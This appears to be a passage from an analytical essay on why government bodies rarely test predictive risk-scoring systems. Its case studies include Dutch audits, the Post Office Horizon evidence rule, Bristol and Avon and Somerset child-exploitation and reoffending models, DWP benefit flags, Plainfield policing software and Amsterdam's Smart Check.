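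Two years later the outcomes are available, but the project manager has moved on, and the yearly review covers the contract price and how often the server was down. The data scientist notices when schools change their attendance codes, but she can't order caseworkers to spend a week on old files. Unlike the inspection of household wiring, testing the council's score isn't required by any rule. The council can therefore go for years without a test, even though nobody decided against one.

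The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines how the Dutch government spends its money, reported that two organisations had outsourced the development and management of algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). One of them, the National Office for Identity Data, could not independently check whether its algorithm judged the quality of passport photographs correctly.

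### The certainty trough

Managers who do think about a system may still see no need to test it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a pattern that could explain this, drawing on *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his study of nuclear missile guidance. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), he calls it an oversimplification to expect the people closest to a technology to trust it most and people who know nothing about it to fear it.

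His curve shows how doubt about a technology changes with distance from the people who produce knowledge about it. Doubt is fairly high among those people, such as the engineers who know what they had to assume to calculate an accuracy figure. It is lowest among people who are committed to the technology and use the figures but did not help produce them. It is highest among people who are hostile to the institution or prefer a rival technology. The dip in the middle is called the certainty trough, although the people in it are the most certain.

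With missiles, the doubters included supporters of manned bombers, who could point out that nobody had ever fired the missiles along the routes they would take in a war. A course paper on MIT OpenCourseWare quotes MacKenzie's observation that different people used the same doubts to argue for bombers, for cancelling the MX missile and for building larger warheads.

MacKenzie says that several pieces of research suggest the curve's pattern, but he draws it only schematically, so it doesn't show how much less a manager doubts than an engineer. The curve also combines distance with commitment. An officer who plans around a missile is further from the test data than the engineer is, but his career may also depend on the missile, and either could explain his confidence.

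In the council, the data scientist knows that the software handles large families badly. The service manager has seen a summary with an error rate and has organised the Monday meeting around the scores. A family that had an unexpected visit has its own reasons to doubt them. The service manager, who is in the trough, doubts the scores least, and she is one of the people who would have to ask for a test.

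The interviews with public-sector modellers described earlier give mixed support for this. The senior police managers who admired a car-accident model for its apparent 100% accuracy fit the curve well. The tax officials do not fit it, because they lost faith in models that left out their favourite indicators even though they too used the models and did not make them.

A manager in the trough still remembers the system and may describe it proudly at conferences. A researcher could distinguish her from a manager who has forgotten about it by asking both what share of the children who enter care had a high score beforehand. The manager who has forgotten the system would have no answer ready, while the confident manager would give a figure that is probably too high.

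### What auditors have counted

For *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) asked 70 government organisations about their AI. They listed 433 systems, of which 120 were in use. The organisations did not know whether 42 of those 120 systems (35%) were meeting expectations.

The other 65% had not necessarily passed a test. An organisation may expect a transcription program to save time and be satisfied that it does, without counting the words it gets wrong. Most of the 433 systems did internal work of this sort, and 82 were for inspection and enforcement, a group that includes models that predict who has broken the rules. So the share of predictive systems with a known precision and recall could be far below 65%. The organisations also supplied all the answers, and the Court did not check them.

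Organisations did not know the results of 72% of their running experiments, which is unsurprising because these weren't finished. But they lacked results for only 17% of the systems they had ended, half the share for the systems they were relying on. Some systems ended because the model predicted poorly, so somebody must have looked at its predictions. Most of the ended systems were experiments, and somebody usually has to decide at the end of an experiment whether to go on, while a system already in use can continue without such a decision.

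This is what one would expect if organisations stop thinking about systems once they are in use, but there are other possible reasons. People may remember abandoned experiments especially clearly, or too favourably, and organisations said that 58% of the ended systems had performed as expected or better. The Court's English summary, *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), also suggests that results may be unknown because nobody set goals in advance. Without goals, an organisation would have trouble judging its system however much attention it paid to it.

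The 2022 audit was smaller but more thorough. The Court examined nine algorithms itself and found that three met all its basic requirements. It chose the nine through a risk analysis, not at random, so the result may not hold for government algorithms in general. Failing the audit also doesn't mean that an algorithm doesn't work, because the requirements covered much more than accuracy. For six of the nine, for example, the organisation did not know which of its staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The Court also found that the Dutch police used the Criminality Anticipation System to forecast where and when incidents were likely, and did not check it for bias.

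*The Inscrutable Code?* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) cites a register of at least 55 automated systems that government in the United Kingdom has used. It describes a "deficient scrutiny problem", in which these systems receive too little public scrutiny at every stage from design to routine use, and Parliament and the courts are poorly equipped to provide it. The article concerns scrutiny by outsiders, so it does not show how many of the 55 systems have been tested by the departments responsible for them. A department could measure a system's recall every year without publishing the results, or publish a long description of a system it had never tested.

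They propose that government carry out an impact assessment while designing a system or before buying it. They also propose that in judicial review, where a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully, the body's duty to be open with the court should include an audit of the algorithm. The impact assessment would at least make somebody ask questions before the purchase, although a department could write a long one without measuring precision. The audit would happen only after someone had been able to bring a case.

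### Arkansas officials in court

A court case exposed the faults in Arkansas's home-care algorithm. Nurses used to visit disabled people at home to assess how much care they needed. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services, hoping to save money, hired a software company to build an algorithm to decide instead. According to Calo and Citron's *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), the change harmed nearly half of the recipients. The system reduced one amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Severely disabled people spent hours alone without access to food, a toilet or medicine.

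A federal court stopped the department from using the system. Officials admitted that they did not know how it worked. Under cross-examination, the department and its partners also admitted that they had missed the errors the claimants uncovered and often lacked the expertise to find such errors.

The algorithm set how much care people would get and did not predict an event, so the case is only indirect evidence about risk scores. If anything, its mistakes were easier to spot than those of a risk score. Anyone who read the amputee's file could have seen the mistake, and the people who lost their care knew immediately. If officials can miss errors like these, they could plausibly miss a child whose score is too low.

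The officials couldn't have examined the program's rules because they lacked the skill, but they didn't need to know anything about software to recognise the amputee's case as a mistake. Calo and Citron also write that the algorithm's authors and vendors were "unable, or unwilling" to explain it, which suggests that they either lacked the skill or wanted to keep its workings secret.

Calo and Citron report that officials in New York were still using the algorithm after the Arkansas case had made its defects public, so forgetting is a poor explanation for its continued use.

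### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts once required something like a test, because section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made anyone who relied on computer evidence show that the system was working properly. That requirement ended in 2000, according to the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. Courts now presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, had recommended this presumption in 1997. The presumption, as quoted in IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), covers "mechanical instruments", which the Commission took to include computers.

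The prosecution therefore doesn't have to test its software. A defendant who thinks the computer was wrong has to find evidence of a fault, and the records that might contain it often belong to the prosecutor or the prosecutor's supplier. In *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, the lawyer Stephen Mason (2025), a longstanding critic of the rule, points out that there is "no accepted presumption" among computer scientists that all software processes are reliable.

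The rule became notorious because of the Post Office prosecutions. Between 1999 and 2015, courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on evidence from Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting software. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) adds that an Act of Parliament quashed these convictions in May 2024.

It is less clear how much the presumption contributed. An article on the website Post Office Scandal says its author knows of no case against a subpostmaster in which anyone quoted it. According to the same article, critics still blame the presumption because if a court assumes that the computer was working, the defendant in effect has to prove that it wasn't. These points could both be right, since lawyers rarely need to cite a rule that everyone takes for granted. The presumption may therefore itself have been a piece of legal infrastructure in Bowker and Star's sense. But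 nobody knows whether section 69 would have saved the subpostmasters, because the Post Office might have produced a witness to say that Horizon was working.

The presumption also has limited bearing on predictions, because it concerns whether a computer did what it was supposed to do. The council's software could calculate every score as its developers intended and still give low scores to half the children who later enter care. Even if Parliament restored section 69, a prosecutor could satisfy it without knowing a system's recall.

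Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice's 2025 call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, covered only criminal cases. A speaker in the Lords debates on the Data (Use and Access) Bill objected that civil courts also presume that computers work correctly. The ministry noted that cases might take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every computer device was working.

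In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have removed the presumption and required prosecutors to offer a "reasonable demonstration" that their hardware and software were reliable. The presumption was still in force when the Lords debated it again on 10 March (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Lord Keen, a Conservative, said that the need to remove it was now clear. Lord Arbuthnot had met the minister and had the impression that she would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules rather than legislation. He welcomed this but said it would leave in place the "absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable. Baroness Kidron called the plan a "quick fix" and asked for a more careful review of the presumption later.

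### Secrecy, cost, skill and fear of the answer

If authorities fail to test because they have stopped noticing their systems, a reminder should prompt them to test. Suppose a university wrote to a random half of the authorities that use predictive systems and asked for the precision and recall of each system. If the authorities that received the letter soon tested much more often than the others, inattention would be a good explanation. If they replied that they couldn't test, or didn't reply at all, something else would probably be stopping them. An audit office could send the same letter, but the results would be harder to interpret, because an authority might test just to avoid embarrassment.

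The 2022 Dutch audit was a much blunter reminder. The state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the organisations to fix the shortcomings, but the Court described the responses of the police and the migration service as "particularly worrying". Forgetting is unlikely to explain those responses, because the audit had already drawn both organisations' attention to their algorithms.

To measure precision and recall, the council needs the model's old scores and the outcomes for the families it scored, but not the supplier's code. Trade secrecy, a common explanation for the lack of testing, therefore prevents a test only if the supplier withholds those scores or the contract forbids the comparison. Secrecy can still stop outsiders from examining the model and stop the council from finding out why the model fails.

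Many systems also have no outside supplier. Of the 287 Dutch systems in use or under trial in 2024, organisations had developed 115 entirely themselves and bought 83. In an earlier audit, *Understanding algorithms* (2021), the Court warned that government could become dependent on suppliers with proprietary rights, but found that it could analyse the algorithms it examined and that none was a black box. If secrecy were the main obstacle, authorities would test the systems they built much more often than similar ones they bought, whereas they would neglect both if they had stopped noticing their systems.

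A system can also go unnoticed because it came with purchased software. One organisation told the Court of Audit that ordinary IT products increasingly contain AI, so there was a real chance of acquiring some without knowing it. Ease of use did not cause this invisibility, and the organisation could ask its suppliers which products contain AI.

The staff time required is a better explanation for skipping some tests than others. Checking 2,000 unflagged claims to estimate the benefits agency's recall, at an hour each, would take one person more than a year. If the manager took those hours from checking flagged claims, her staff would find about 21 errors in that time instead of about 400. She would struggle to defend that to anyone who judged her by the number of errors found.

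An agency can measure precision for almost nothing by tallying how many of the flagged claims were flagged correctly. Cost is therefore a plausible reason for measuring precision but not recall, but it explains very little if the agency doesn't even keep that tally. An agency short of money might also have minutes showing that someone proposed a test and was overruled. Such minutes wouldn't exist if the agency had stopped noticing the system.

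Several Dutch organisations named lack of expertise among the obstacles to developing and using AI, and the Arkansas officials admitted to the same problem. Offering authorities a free statistician could show whether this is what prevents testing. An authority that lacked only the skill would accept and supply the records, while one that saw no need to test would probably ignore the offer.

Police forces in England and Wales may soon provide a rough version of this experiment. According to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, the government has given £75 million to a new national centre, PoliceAI. Its interim director promises forces tools that have been "rigorously tested". If forces that never tested anything themselves start asking the centre for error rates, they probably lacked the skill to test. But the Home Office expects the centre to free up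 6 million hours of police time a year by 2028, so the centre has some reason to hope for favourable test results.

An authority may also prefer not to know how well a system works, because a bad result could force it to stop using the system, reopen old decisions and pay compensation. The Court of Audit noticed a similar but milder incentive. EU law sets strict requirements for high-risk AI, and organisations classify their own systems, so they have a reason to choose a low risk category. The Court did not show that any organisation had misclassified a system for this reason.

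The Post Office is a stronger example, because it can hardly have stopped noticing Horizon when subpostmasters fought the system for years. Lord Beamish, a campaigner on one side of the dispute, told the Lords that the Post Office had spent over £100 million of public money defending its position on Horizon. He added that it was now opposing the first appeal over Capture, an older program, although it had earlier told campaigners that it had no information about Capture.

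Avoiding a test is different from hiding a known fault. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* refers to revelations that the English courts service covered up a software bug that caused evidence to be lost or appear lost. If that is right, people in the service knew about the bug. An authority that avoids testing because it prefers not to know about faults is harder to catch, because it has no known faults to hide.

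An authority that avoids tests because it fears the results might still be identifiable by which systems it tests. It would test those for which a bad result would matter little, such as a forecast of calls to its switchboard, and avoid testing those for which a bad result would reopen thousands of decisions. An authority that had merely stopped noticing its systems would have no reason to treat the two kinds differently. An email in which a manager turned down a proposed test would rule out forgetting in that case, though it might not show whether the manager was worried about the result or the cost of the test.

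## A case from start to finish: risk scores in Bristol and Avon and Somerset

In Bristol, the council and the police measured how well their predictive models worked, at least for some years, but two of the models were shut down only after council staff had stopped trusting them. The fullest account is Wilding and Burgess's 2026 investigation for the newsroom Liberty Investigates and the magazine WIRED, which draws on hundreds of pages from public records requests and on interviews with people who ran or studied the project.

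### A database for spotting trouble early

In 2014 Avon and Somerset Police, whose area includes Bristol, faced deep budget cuts, and an official report had criticised the force for not following procedures to protect some victims of domestic abuse. The manager in charge of the force's performance saw predictive analytics as the answer. At the city council, work with families was led by Gary Davies, who had earlier been a chief superintendent in the police. He wanted more data because his staff could easily recognise a family in crisis but not one whose troubles were just beginning. A school might know that a child was missing more and more lessons, and the police might know that the child had recently witnessed domestic abuse, but neither fact alone would necessarily bring in social services.

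From 2015 a joint team called Insight Bristol worked on this problem in a city police station. Its Think Family Database, launched in 2016, combined records from schools, housing, social care and the police. It now covers about 475,000 current and former residents, according to The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* (2026). The team didn't ask residents for consent but relied on "legal gateways", laws that let public bodies share personal data when their duties require it.

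A police data scientist then led the project's work on risk models, including one for child sexual exploitation. Bristol City Council's *How your data is used in modelling* explains that this model had two parts. The first added up known risk factors in police data, such as going missing. The second used wider data from the database to look for children who resembled those whom key workers had already identified as victims. The software combined the two into one score for each child.

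A second model, for criminal exploitation, followed in 2019. According to the council, it only added up risk factors from police data, because there was "not yet a clearly defined group of criminally exploited children" from which to build a predictive model. Wilding and Burgess describe a model that also used rent arrears and free school meals, so it may have changed later. The lack of a defined group would also have made testing difficult, since the council couldn't calculate recall without a list of known victims.

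### The weekly accuracy measure

*Data scores as governance*, a 2018 study by Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab, includes interviews with managers and data scientists in Bristol. They said about 450 frontline workers could open the system and about 150 used it regularly. The council had built it in-house partly so that its own staff could explain it. A data scientist said that with an outside supplier's black box, "no one really knows how it works".

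Each week the software compared the children flagged by the sexual-exploitation model with a target group, presumably children already known to be victims. It combined precision and recall into one measure of accuracy and, if this fell below a set threshold, alerted the team that the model needed rebuilding. These checks tested the model regularly, but only against known cases. An undiscovered victim whom the model flagged would count as a false alarm, and one whom it missed would not affect the measure.

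The team had not evaluated how frontline staff used the scores, which interviewees put down to a lack of resources and ability. But it had tried to prevent automation bias. A data scientist feared that a worker who saw a number on the screen would "think it must be right because the computer's told me that". The designers therefore avoided red, amber and green, did not label anyone "high risk", and put a paragraph next to each score explaining the reasons for it.

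In 2021 the council told the campaign group Big Brother Watch that the sexual-exploitation model had a precision of around 80% and had flagged around 450 children. Hurfurt pointed out in *How a police and council database is predicting if your child is at risk* (2021) that about 90 of them may therefore have been false alarms. But even perfect precision would not have shown that the model was useful. Davies told Wilding and Burgess that social workers or family workers were already working with most of the highest-scoring children. "Most of the output told you what you already knew," he said. A list copied from the social workers' files would also have had high precision, but it would not have helped anyone find the families whose troubles were just beginning.

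Outsiders were often more impressed. The database won a public-sector award in 2019, and a profile published by the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation credits the team's risk models with "state of the art analytics".

### The switch to police data

The police wanted to score children the same way across their whole area, which covers five councils. They tried to arrange data sharing with the other councils, but the talks stalled. The force then stopped using Bristol City Council's data and relied on its own. Wilding and Burgess take this explanation from a 2023 review by the non-profit Social Finance, which linked the switch to a sudden drop in the perceived quality of the scores.

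Police data covered victims and perpetrators of crime, but not the school and family circumstances that the sexual-exploitation model had used before. A girl who kept missing school but was unknown to the police could have scored highly under the old arrangement, but the new one gave the software almost no data about her. Burglars have plenty of police records, which may be why some of them scored above recent victims of sexual offences.

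The council's description says the criminal-exploitation model used only police data from the start. If that is right, the switch explains less about this model. One staff member told the reviewers that girls staff knew to be criminally exploited "don't come up". The model might always have missed them, or it might have gained council data after the council wrote its description and then lost it.

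The council staff soon lost faith in the scores. One said they wouldn't mention a score in a meeting because they weren't confident it was accurate enough. Another used to go through a list of 30 names, emailing colleagues and checking the details, but it took so much time that they "kind of stopped doing that".

The team had designed its weekly accuracy measure to catch this kind of decline. If the measure was still running and still used a list of known victims, it should have fallen when those victims disappeared from the results. The published accounts mention complaints from staff but no alert. Perhaps the team had switched the measure off, recalculated it for the new model, or received an alert and done nothing.

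### The missing source code

Bristol City Council and Somerset Council, which was planning a similar system, had commissioned the Social Finance review. The review found that the database helped child protection staff respond sooner. But it called the risk models the "weakest element" of the project, because their inaccuracy had made them less useful.

The reviewers also wanted to test the models themselves, but couldn't because nobody could find the source code or the list of variables. Rob Procter, a University of Warwick professor who advised on the review, said that the team had not documented how it built the models in nearly enough detail. The council had avoided an outside supplier because it didn't want a black box, but without the code and adequate documentation, its own models were a black box too.

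The reviewers could have measured precision and recall without the code if the council had kept the old scores. The published extracts from the review don't show whether the scores were also missing or whether the reviewers needed the code to examine how the models worked.

Elle Pearson, a doctoral researcher who interviewed more than a dozen police and council staff, offers a likely reason for the gaps. When she began, nobody could tell her which system used which data, and in some cases a single person may have been creating the models. If that person changed jobs, what only they knew about the models could be lost, even if everyone else could still see the system.

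The two exploitation models closed in May 2023, according to a freedom of information response cited in The Bristol Cable's *Surveillance isn’t safeguarding* (2026). According to the article, the council found them "not fit for operational use" after an independent review. Wilding and Burgess put the review and the closure at about the same time and attribute the phrase to council staff. The staff probably complained first, since the review quotes them, but neither authority appears to have kept records of why the models closed.

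Bristol City Council's public account of the review is much more favourable. *Insight Bristol* reports that the database saves staff time and gives a comprehensive view of a family's vulnerability, but does not mention what the reviewers thought of the risk models. The only model it still lists predicts which young people will be out of education, employment and training after they finish school.

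### Police performance data

The exploitation models were a small part of the police's programme. Wilding and Burgess count at least 23 models, including ones that predict who is likely to go missing, miss a court date or suffer domestic abuse. Avon and Somerset Police's *Data science* says the force has deployed 40 to 50 models since 2013. The force's Offender Management App brings together information about known offenders. In an opinion piece, The Bristol Cable (2020) reported that about 250,000 people had a score from 1 to 100 for their likelihood of reoffending, with violent crimes counting for more.

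In response to records requests, the police released more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 models used between 2017 and 2024. Wilding and Burgess gave the data to Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems. Eticas found that most of the models had low precision. It also found sharp shifts in the results for several models, which it called "not typic​al of well-governed models in operational use". One model, used to help predict who would commit burglary, appeared to have a precision below 10% for more than three years, meaning that over nine in ten people it flagged would not have gone on to offend.

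The force replied that it had never deployed the burglary model, and that the automated audit had used a "static file" that nobody deleted after the decision not to deploy. If that is right, officers did not act on those flags, and three years of bad figures may be little more than one bad result repeated. Someone may even have sensibly decided against a poor model. But the software would also have gone on auditing an abandoned model for years, which suggests that nobody was paying much attention to the results.

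Low precision can also look worse than it is when the predicted event is rare. Suppose one in 500 people on file commits a burglary in a given year. An officer who picked names at random would be right 0.2% of the time, so a model with a precision of 9% would be right 45 times as often. That level of precision might justify sending people a leaflet about support services, but not searching their homes.

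The model behind the Offender Management App did much better. Avon and Somerset Police's *Predictive Data Science Models* (2025) reports a precision of 75.5%, a recall of 33.9% and an accuracy of 99.2%. The model flagged about one in three of the people who reoffended, and about one in four of those it flagged did not reoffend.

If these figures all come from the same test, it is possible to work out how common reoffending was in the data. Call the share of people who reoffended *p*. The model missed 66.1% of them, or 0.661*p*. For every 75.5 correct flags there were 24.5 wrong ones, so the wrong flags came to 0.339*p* × 24.5/75.5, or 0.110*p*. Together these errors made up 0.75% of all cases (the unrounded accuracy is 99.25%). So 0.771*p* = 0.75%, and *p* is about 0.98%. For every 100,000 people, the results would look like this:

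| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 331 | 107 | 438 |
| Not flagged | 645 | 98,917 | 99,562 |
| Total | 976 | 99,024 | 100,000 |

The 99.2% accuracy is therefore almost meaningless, since a model that flagged nobody would have scored 99.0%. The model is still useful, because about 76% of the people it flagged reoffended, compared with 0.65% of the others. An officer could reasonably use it to decide whom to look at first, but would be wrong to assume that it had flagged most of the people who would reoffend.

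Other figures in the same release are harder to believe. The model for repeat violence by adults has a precision of 98.5% and a recall of 99.6%, so it missed only about four in every 1,000 adults who were violent again. It would be surprising if the force could predict nearly all repeat violence by adults but only a third of reoffending in general. The two models may define their outcomes very differently, or the test data for the violence model may have included information that the police recorded after the violence, a common mistake known as leakage.

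The release also gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, which summarises all four kinds of result in one number, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. For the offender model it gives 0.71, but the table above gives

(331 × 98,917 − 107 × 645) ÷ √(438 × 976 × 99,024 × 99,562) ≈ 0.50.

The published figures may come from different tests, or one of them may be wrong. Outsiders can't easily find out which, because the force said it keeps only the final scores, not the numbers of true and false positives.

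The force's ethical review is equally hard to follow. In 2016 its ethics committee advised it to use predictive analytics cautiously, make sure there was no bias and inform the public. The committee does not appear to have discussed the subject after 2017. The force says on its website that a separate data science ethics group reviews every product and project, but a spokesperson told Wilding and Burgess that this group had never met, because no model had raised potential ethical issues. Someone must therefore have decided that the models raised no issues without the group meeting to review them.

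### How the case fits the four links

The case gives little support to the idea that people stop noticing a system that is easy to use. The council staff knew about the scores, disliked them, and complained that they couldn't see how the system worked. One felt uncomfortable using the sexual-exploitation model because of "the lack of transparency on where the numbers come from".

The worker who gave up on the 30 names did so because checking them was slow, not because the scores were convenient, and may have ignored the list from then on instead of following it. The case is therefore not a clear example of convenience leading an official to check less. Davies says that his staff never relied on the scores "because they didn't understand it and they didn't value it". If he is right, errors in the scores did less harm than critics fear, but the scores also did little to protect children even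 when they were accurate.

Davies led the project, so he has an interest in playing down any harm. An earlier document also contradicts him. According to *Data scores as governance*, the council wrote that it had used the highest scores to allocate 243 cases to key workers in one year. Debbie Watson, a professor at the University of Bristol who has studied the project since 2022, also thinks the models seriously affected some young people. Most likely, staff used the scores less as they came to trust them less, and Davies is describing the later years.

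Both authorities did some testing. The council's team had a weekly accuracy measure, and the police accumulated thousands of performance scores, but there is little sign that anyone had to act on a bad result. The force says that it updates models with problems or turns them off, and its decision not to use the burglary model may be an example. But the exploitation models seem to have ended because the people who used them complained. The case is better evidence of unclear responsibility and poor record-keeping than of convenience leading people to forget about a system.

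The database fits Bowker and Star's remark better than the models do. It saved time, staff valued it, and it outlasted both exploitation models. But in 2018 a data scientist said that its arrest records included false names and wrong dates of birth, which the team could see but not correct because other departments owned the original records. A social worker who opens a family's page could not easily know this. The database mainly displays records and does not make predictions, so it only indirectly supports the claim about predictive systems.

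Without the lost records, nobody can say how many children the models scored wrongly or what happened to them as a result. If the authorities still have the old scores, they could compare them with later social care records and estimate how many known victims the models missed. That estimate would leave out children whose exploitation nobody discovered. The comparison also would not show whether a social worker visited a family because of its score, unless someone wrote the reason down at the time.

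### John Pegram's challenge and later developments

People on these databases have struggled to learn what the authorities hold about them. John Pegram, who leads a police accountability group in Bristol, heard about the Offender Management App in 2023 and asked the police early the next year how they were using his data. They refused to say, but months later, after he had hired solicitors, they confirmed that he was on the app. In 2025 they told him that he had a profile but no risk score, because he had not been linked to an offence in the past two years. He wants the police to delete his details and scrap the app. In July 2025 his lawyers notified the force that he intended to bring a legal challenge, the latest step that Wilding and Burgess report.

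A mother whom The Bristol Cable calls Naila had similar trouble with the council. A man assaulted her 14-year-old son outside his school in March 2025, and she says the police then referred the boy to social services as at risk of exploitation. When she asked the council what information it held on him, it wanted the boy to send a letter of consent from his school email account. The exploitation models had closed almost two years earlier, so a current score from them can't explain the referral. An old score might have influenced how people saw him, but she has not been able to find out whether he ever had one.

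Public interest in the case has grown since the investigation. The Children's Commissioner for England, Rachel de Souza, called the findings "deeply concerning", and Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance Bristol Townhall* advertised a public meeting about the force's crime-predicting tools for 1 October 2026. Anyone who asks the police about their use of "AI" may still not be told about the risk models. When Avon and Somerset Police answered such a question in 2026, they took the term to mean standalone products, such as Microsoft Copilot Chat, and not every police system that contains some AI.

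The force told Wilding and Burgess that it was now looking for an independent party to review its models. The reviewer will need to know how many flags were right and how many wrong, so the police will have to start recording those numbers or work them out again from the original data.

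## How hidden systems are brought back into view, and what tests then find

Avon and Somerset Police are looking for a reviewer, who will have to decide what to ask about models that officers take for granted. Bowker and Star faced a similar problem with hospital forms and lists of diseases. They used infrastructural inversion, which they describe as a struggle against the tendency of infrastructure to disappear. A researcher focuses on the background arrangements and asks how far they explain results that people usually credit to heroic individuals or social movements.

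Bowker and Star borrow an example from the sociologist Howard Becker. Parking attendants, ticket takers and theatre rentals all depend on the convention that a concert lasts about three hours, so an eight-hour piece is very expensive to stage and audiences rarely hear one. A history of music that dealt only with composers would miss this.

### Questions to ask about an easy system

Bowker and Star advise questioning "every apparently natural easiness" and finding out whose effort lies behind it. In the family services department, this could lead to the following questions.

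| What seems easy | The work behind it | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The 74 is on the first page of the file | Software matches school, police and council records to one family | How often does it match the wrong people? |
| A score over 70 means a visit | Somebody chose 70 | How many children who later entered care had scored below it? |
| The records show who entered care | Social workers and courts decided each case | Would another office have decided the same way? |
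| The scores appear every morning | The data scientist fills the gaps when school data arrives late | What score does a family get when its data is missing? |
| Nobody has complained | A family would first have to find out about its score | Who could complain, and to whom? |

Someone could answer several of these by spending a day with the data scientist, but the threshold question requires a count. Inversion works well for finding where errors could enter a system. It doesn't measure how many there are, and Bowker and Star didn't offer it as a test of accuracy.

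Bringing a hidden system into view can also help the people it sorts. Becker learned from a relative at an airline that its clerks called a very angry customer "an irate". The next time he had trouble with a ticket, he rang the airline, said calmly that he was an irate and got unusually quick service.

Authorities sometimes have a reason to hide a system's results. Bowker and Star retell an episode from Thomas Mann's novel *The Magic Mountain*, in which a recovered patient who doesn't want to leave the sanatorium dips her thermometer in hot water to fake a fever. The doctors replace it with one that has no markings, which they call the "silent sister". A benefits agency might similarly hide its fraud scores to stop people from manipulating them. But people who can't see their scores can't notice errors in them, so the agency would need another way to find its mistakes.

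### Housing benefit: the pilot and three years of use

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses an automated system to flag housing benefit claims that may be wrong for officials to review. When the department extended the system to all housing benefit claimants, it cited a pilot in which two out of three "high risk" claims were being paid the wrong amount. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) compares that pilot result with what happened after the extension.

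The campaign group obtained official figures for three years of live use. The Guardian reported from these figures that two-thirds of the flagged claims were legitimate. Precision had therefore fallen from about 67% in the pilot to about 33%. More than 200,000 people had been wrongly investigated, and officials had spent about £4.4 million on checks that saved no money. If precision had stayed at the pilot's level, roughly half as many people would have been reviewed needlessly.

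The department didn't need a new study to find this out. Each review already showed whether the claim was right, so someone only had to add up the results and compare them with the pilot.

The published totals don't explain the fall. The pilot may have covered only the claims with the highest scores, while the national scheme also covered lower-scoring claims. The early reviews may have corrected many long-standing errors and left fewer for later reviews to find, in which case the lower precision would partly be a sign of success. People's incomes may also have changed in ways the model had not learned. The department could partly separate these explanations by comparing claims with the same score in different years. If precision fell even among those claims, a lower threshold could not be the whole explanation.

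A precision of one in three may still be much better than choosing claims at random. The figures cover only flagged claims, so they cannot be used to calculate recall.

### Crime predictions in Plainfield

Crime predictions are harder to test, because when officers visit a predicted place and nothing happens, the software may have been wrong or the officers may have deterred the crime. *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains how The Markup, an American news organisation, dealt with this. It already had predictions from Geolitica, formerly PredPol, from an earlier investigation of bias. It then needed to know where officers had gone so that it could exclude those places.

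Only the police department in Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied patrol records covering a long enough period. Officers had visited the predicted places so rarely that the journalists at first assumed the records were incomplete.

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 predictions made by policing software from February to December 2018 with the crimes later reported. Fewer than 100 predictions matched a crime of the predicted type, a success rate below half a percent. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults, and 0.1% for burglaries.

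These rates are very low, but whether the software did worse than chance depends on how often crimes happened in other places. If a randomly chosen place had a 0.05% chance of a reported burglary during the same period, the software did twice as well as chance. If the chance was 0.2%, an officer would have done better by picking places at random. A comparison with the streets that had the most crime the year before would be even more useful, since the police could make that list without buying software. The Markup has published its code and data, so other researchers can check the calculation and try such comparisons.

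Leaving out the patrolled places could have made the software look worse than it was, if officers chose the places where they most expected a crime. In Plainfield this probably made little difference, because they visited so few. Unreported crimes are a bigger problem, since a correct prediction of an unreported burglary would count as a mistake.

Even if the burglary predictions beat chance, a success rate of 0.1% is too low to be useful in practice, because officers would have to visit about a thousand predicted places for each reported burglary. The police seem to have ignored most of the predictions anyway, so Plainfield is poor evidence that officers defer to convenient software, but better evidence that a department can pay for a system without finding out whether it works.

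### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam ran its own test before putting a model into regular use. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun, MIT Technology Review, 2025) describes Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications needed further investigation. The city left out characteristics such as nationality and gender, but tests on past cases showed that the model wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The developers reduced the gap by changing the weight of different cases in the training data.

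In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications for about three months. The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at identifying the applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned it.

The trial shows why an authority can't rely entirely on old cases, even if it has used them carefully. The correction had worked on past applications but failed on new ones. Three months was long enough to show this because investigators could quickly reach a result on a welfare application.

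Comparing the model with the caseworkers was also useful. If the city had calculated only the model's precision, it might have kept a model that was moderately good at a task its staff already did just as well. It would have missed the new bias if it had not compared groups.

### Why authorities cancel systems

Few cancellations follow such a deliberate trial. Of the 61 paused or cancelled projects that Carnegie UK examined, 31 ended after the authority had put them into use, 9 after a pilot, and 3 during development. The remaining 18 were bans or moratoriums that authorities adopted in advance, mostly on facial recognition.

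The researchers also recorded why each project ended, often giving more than one reason.

| Reason | Projects |
|---|---|
| The authority doubted that the system was effective | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| The authority's concerns about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |

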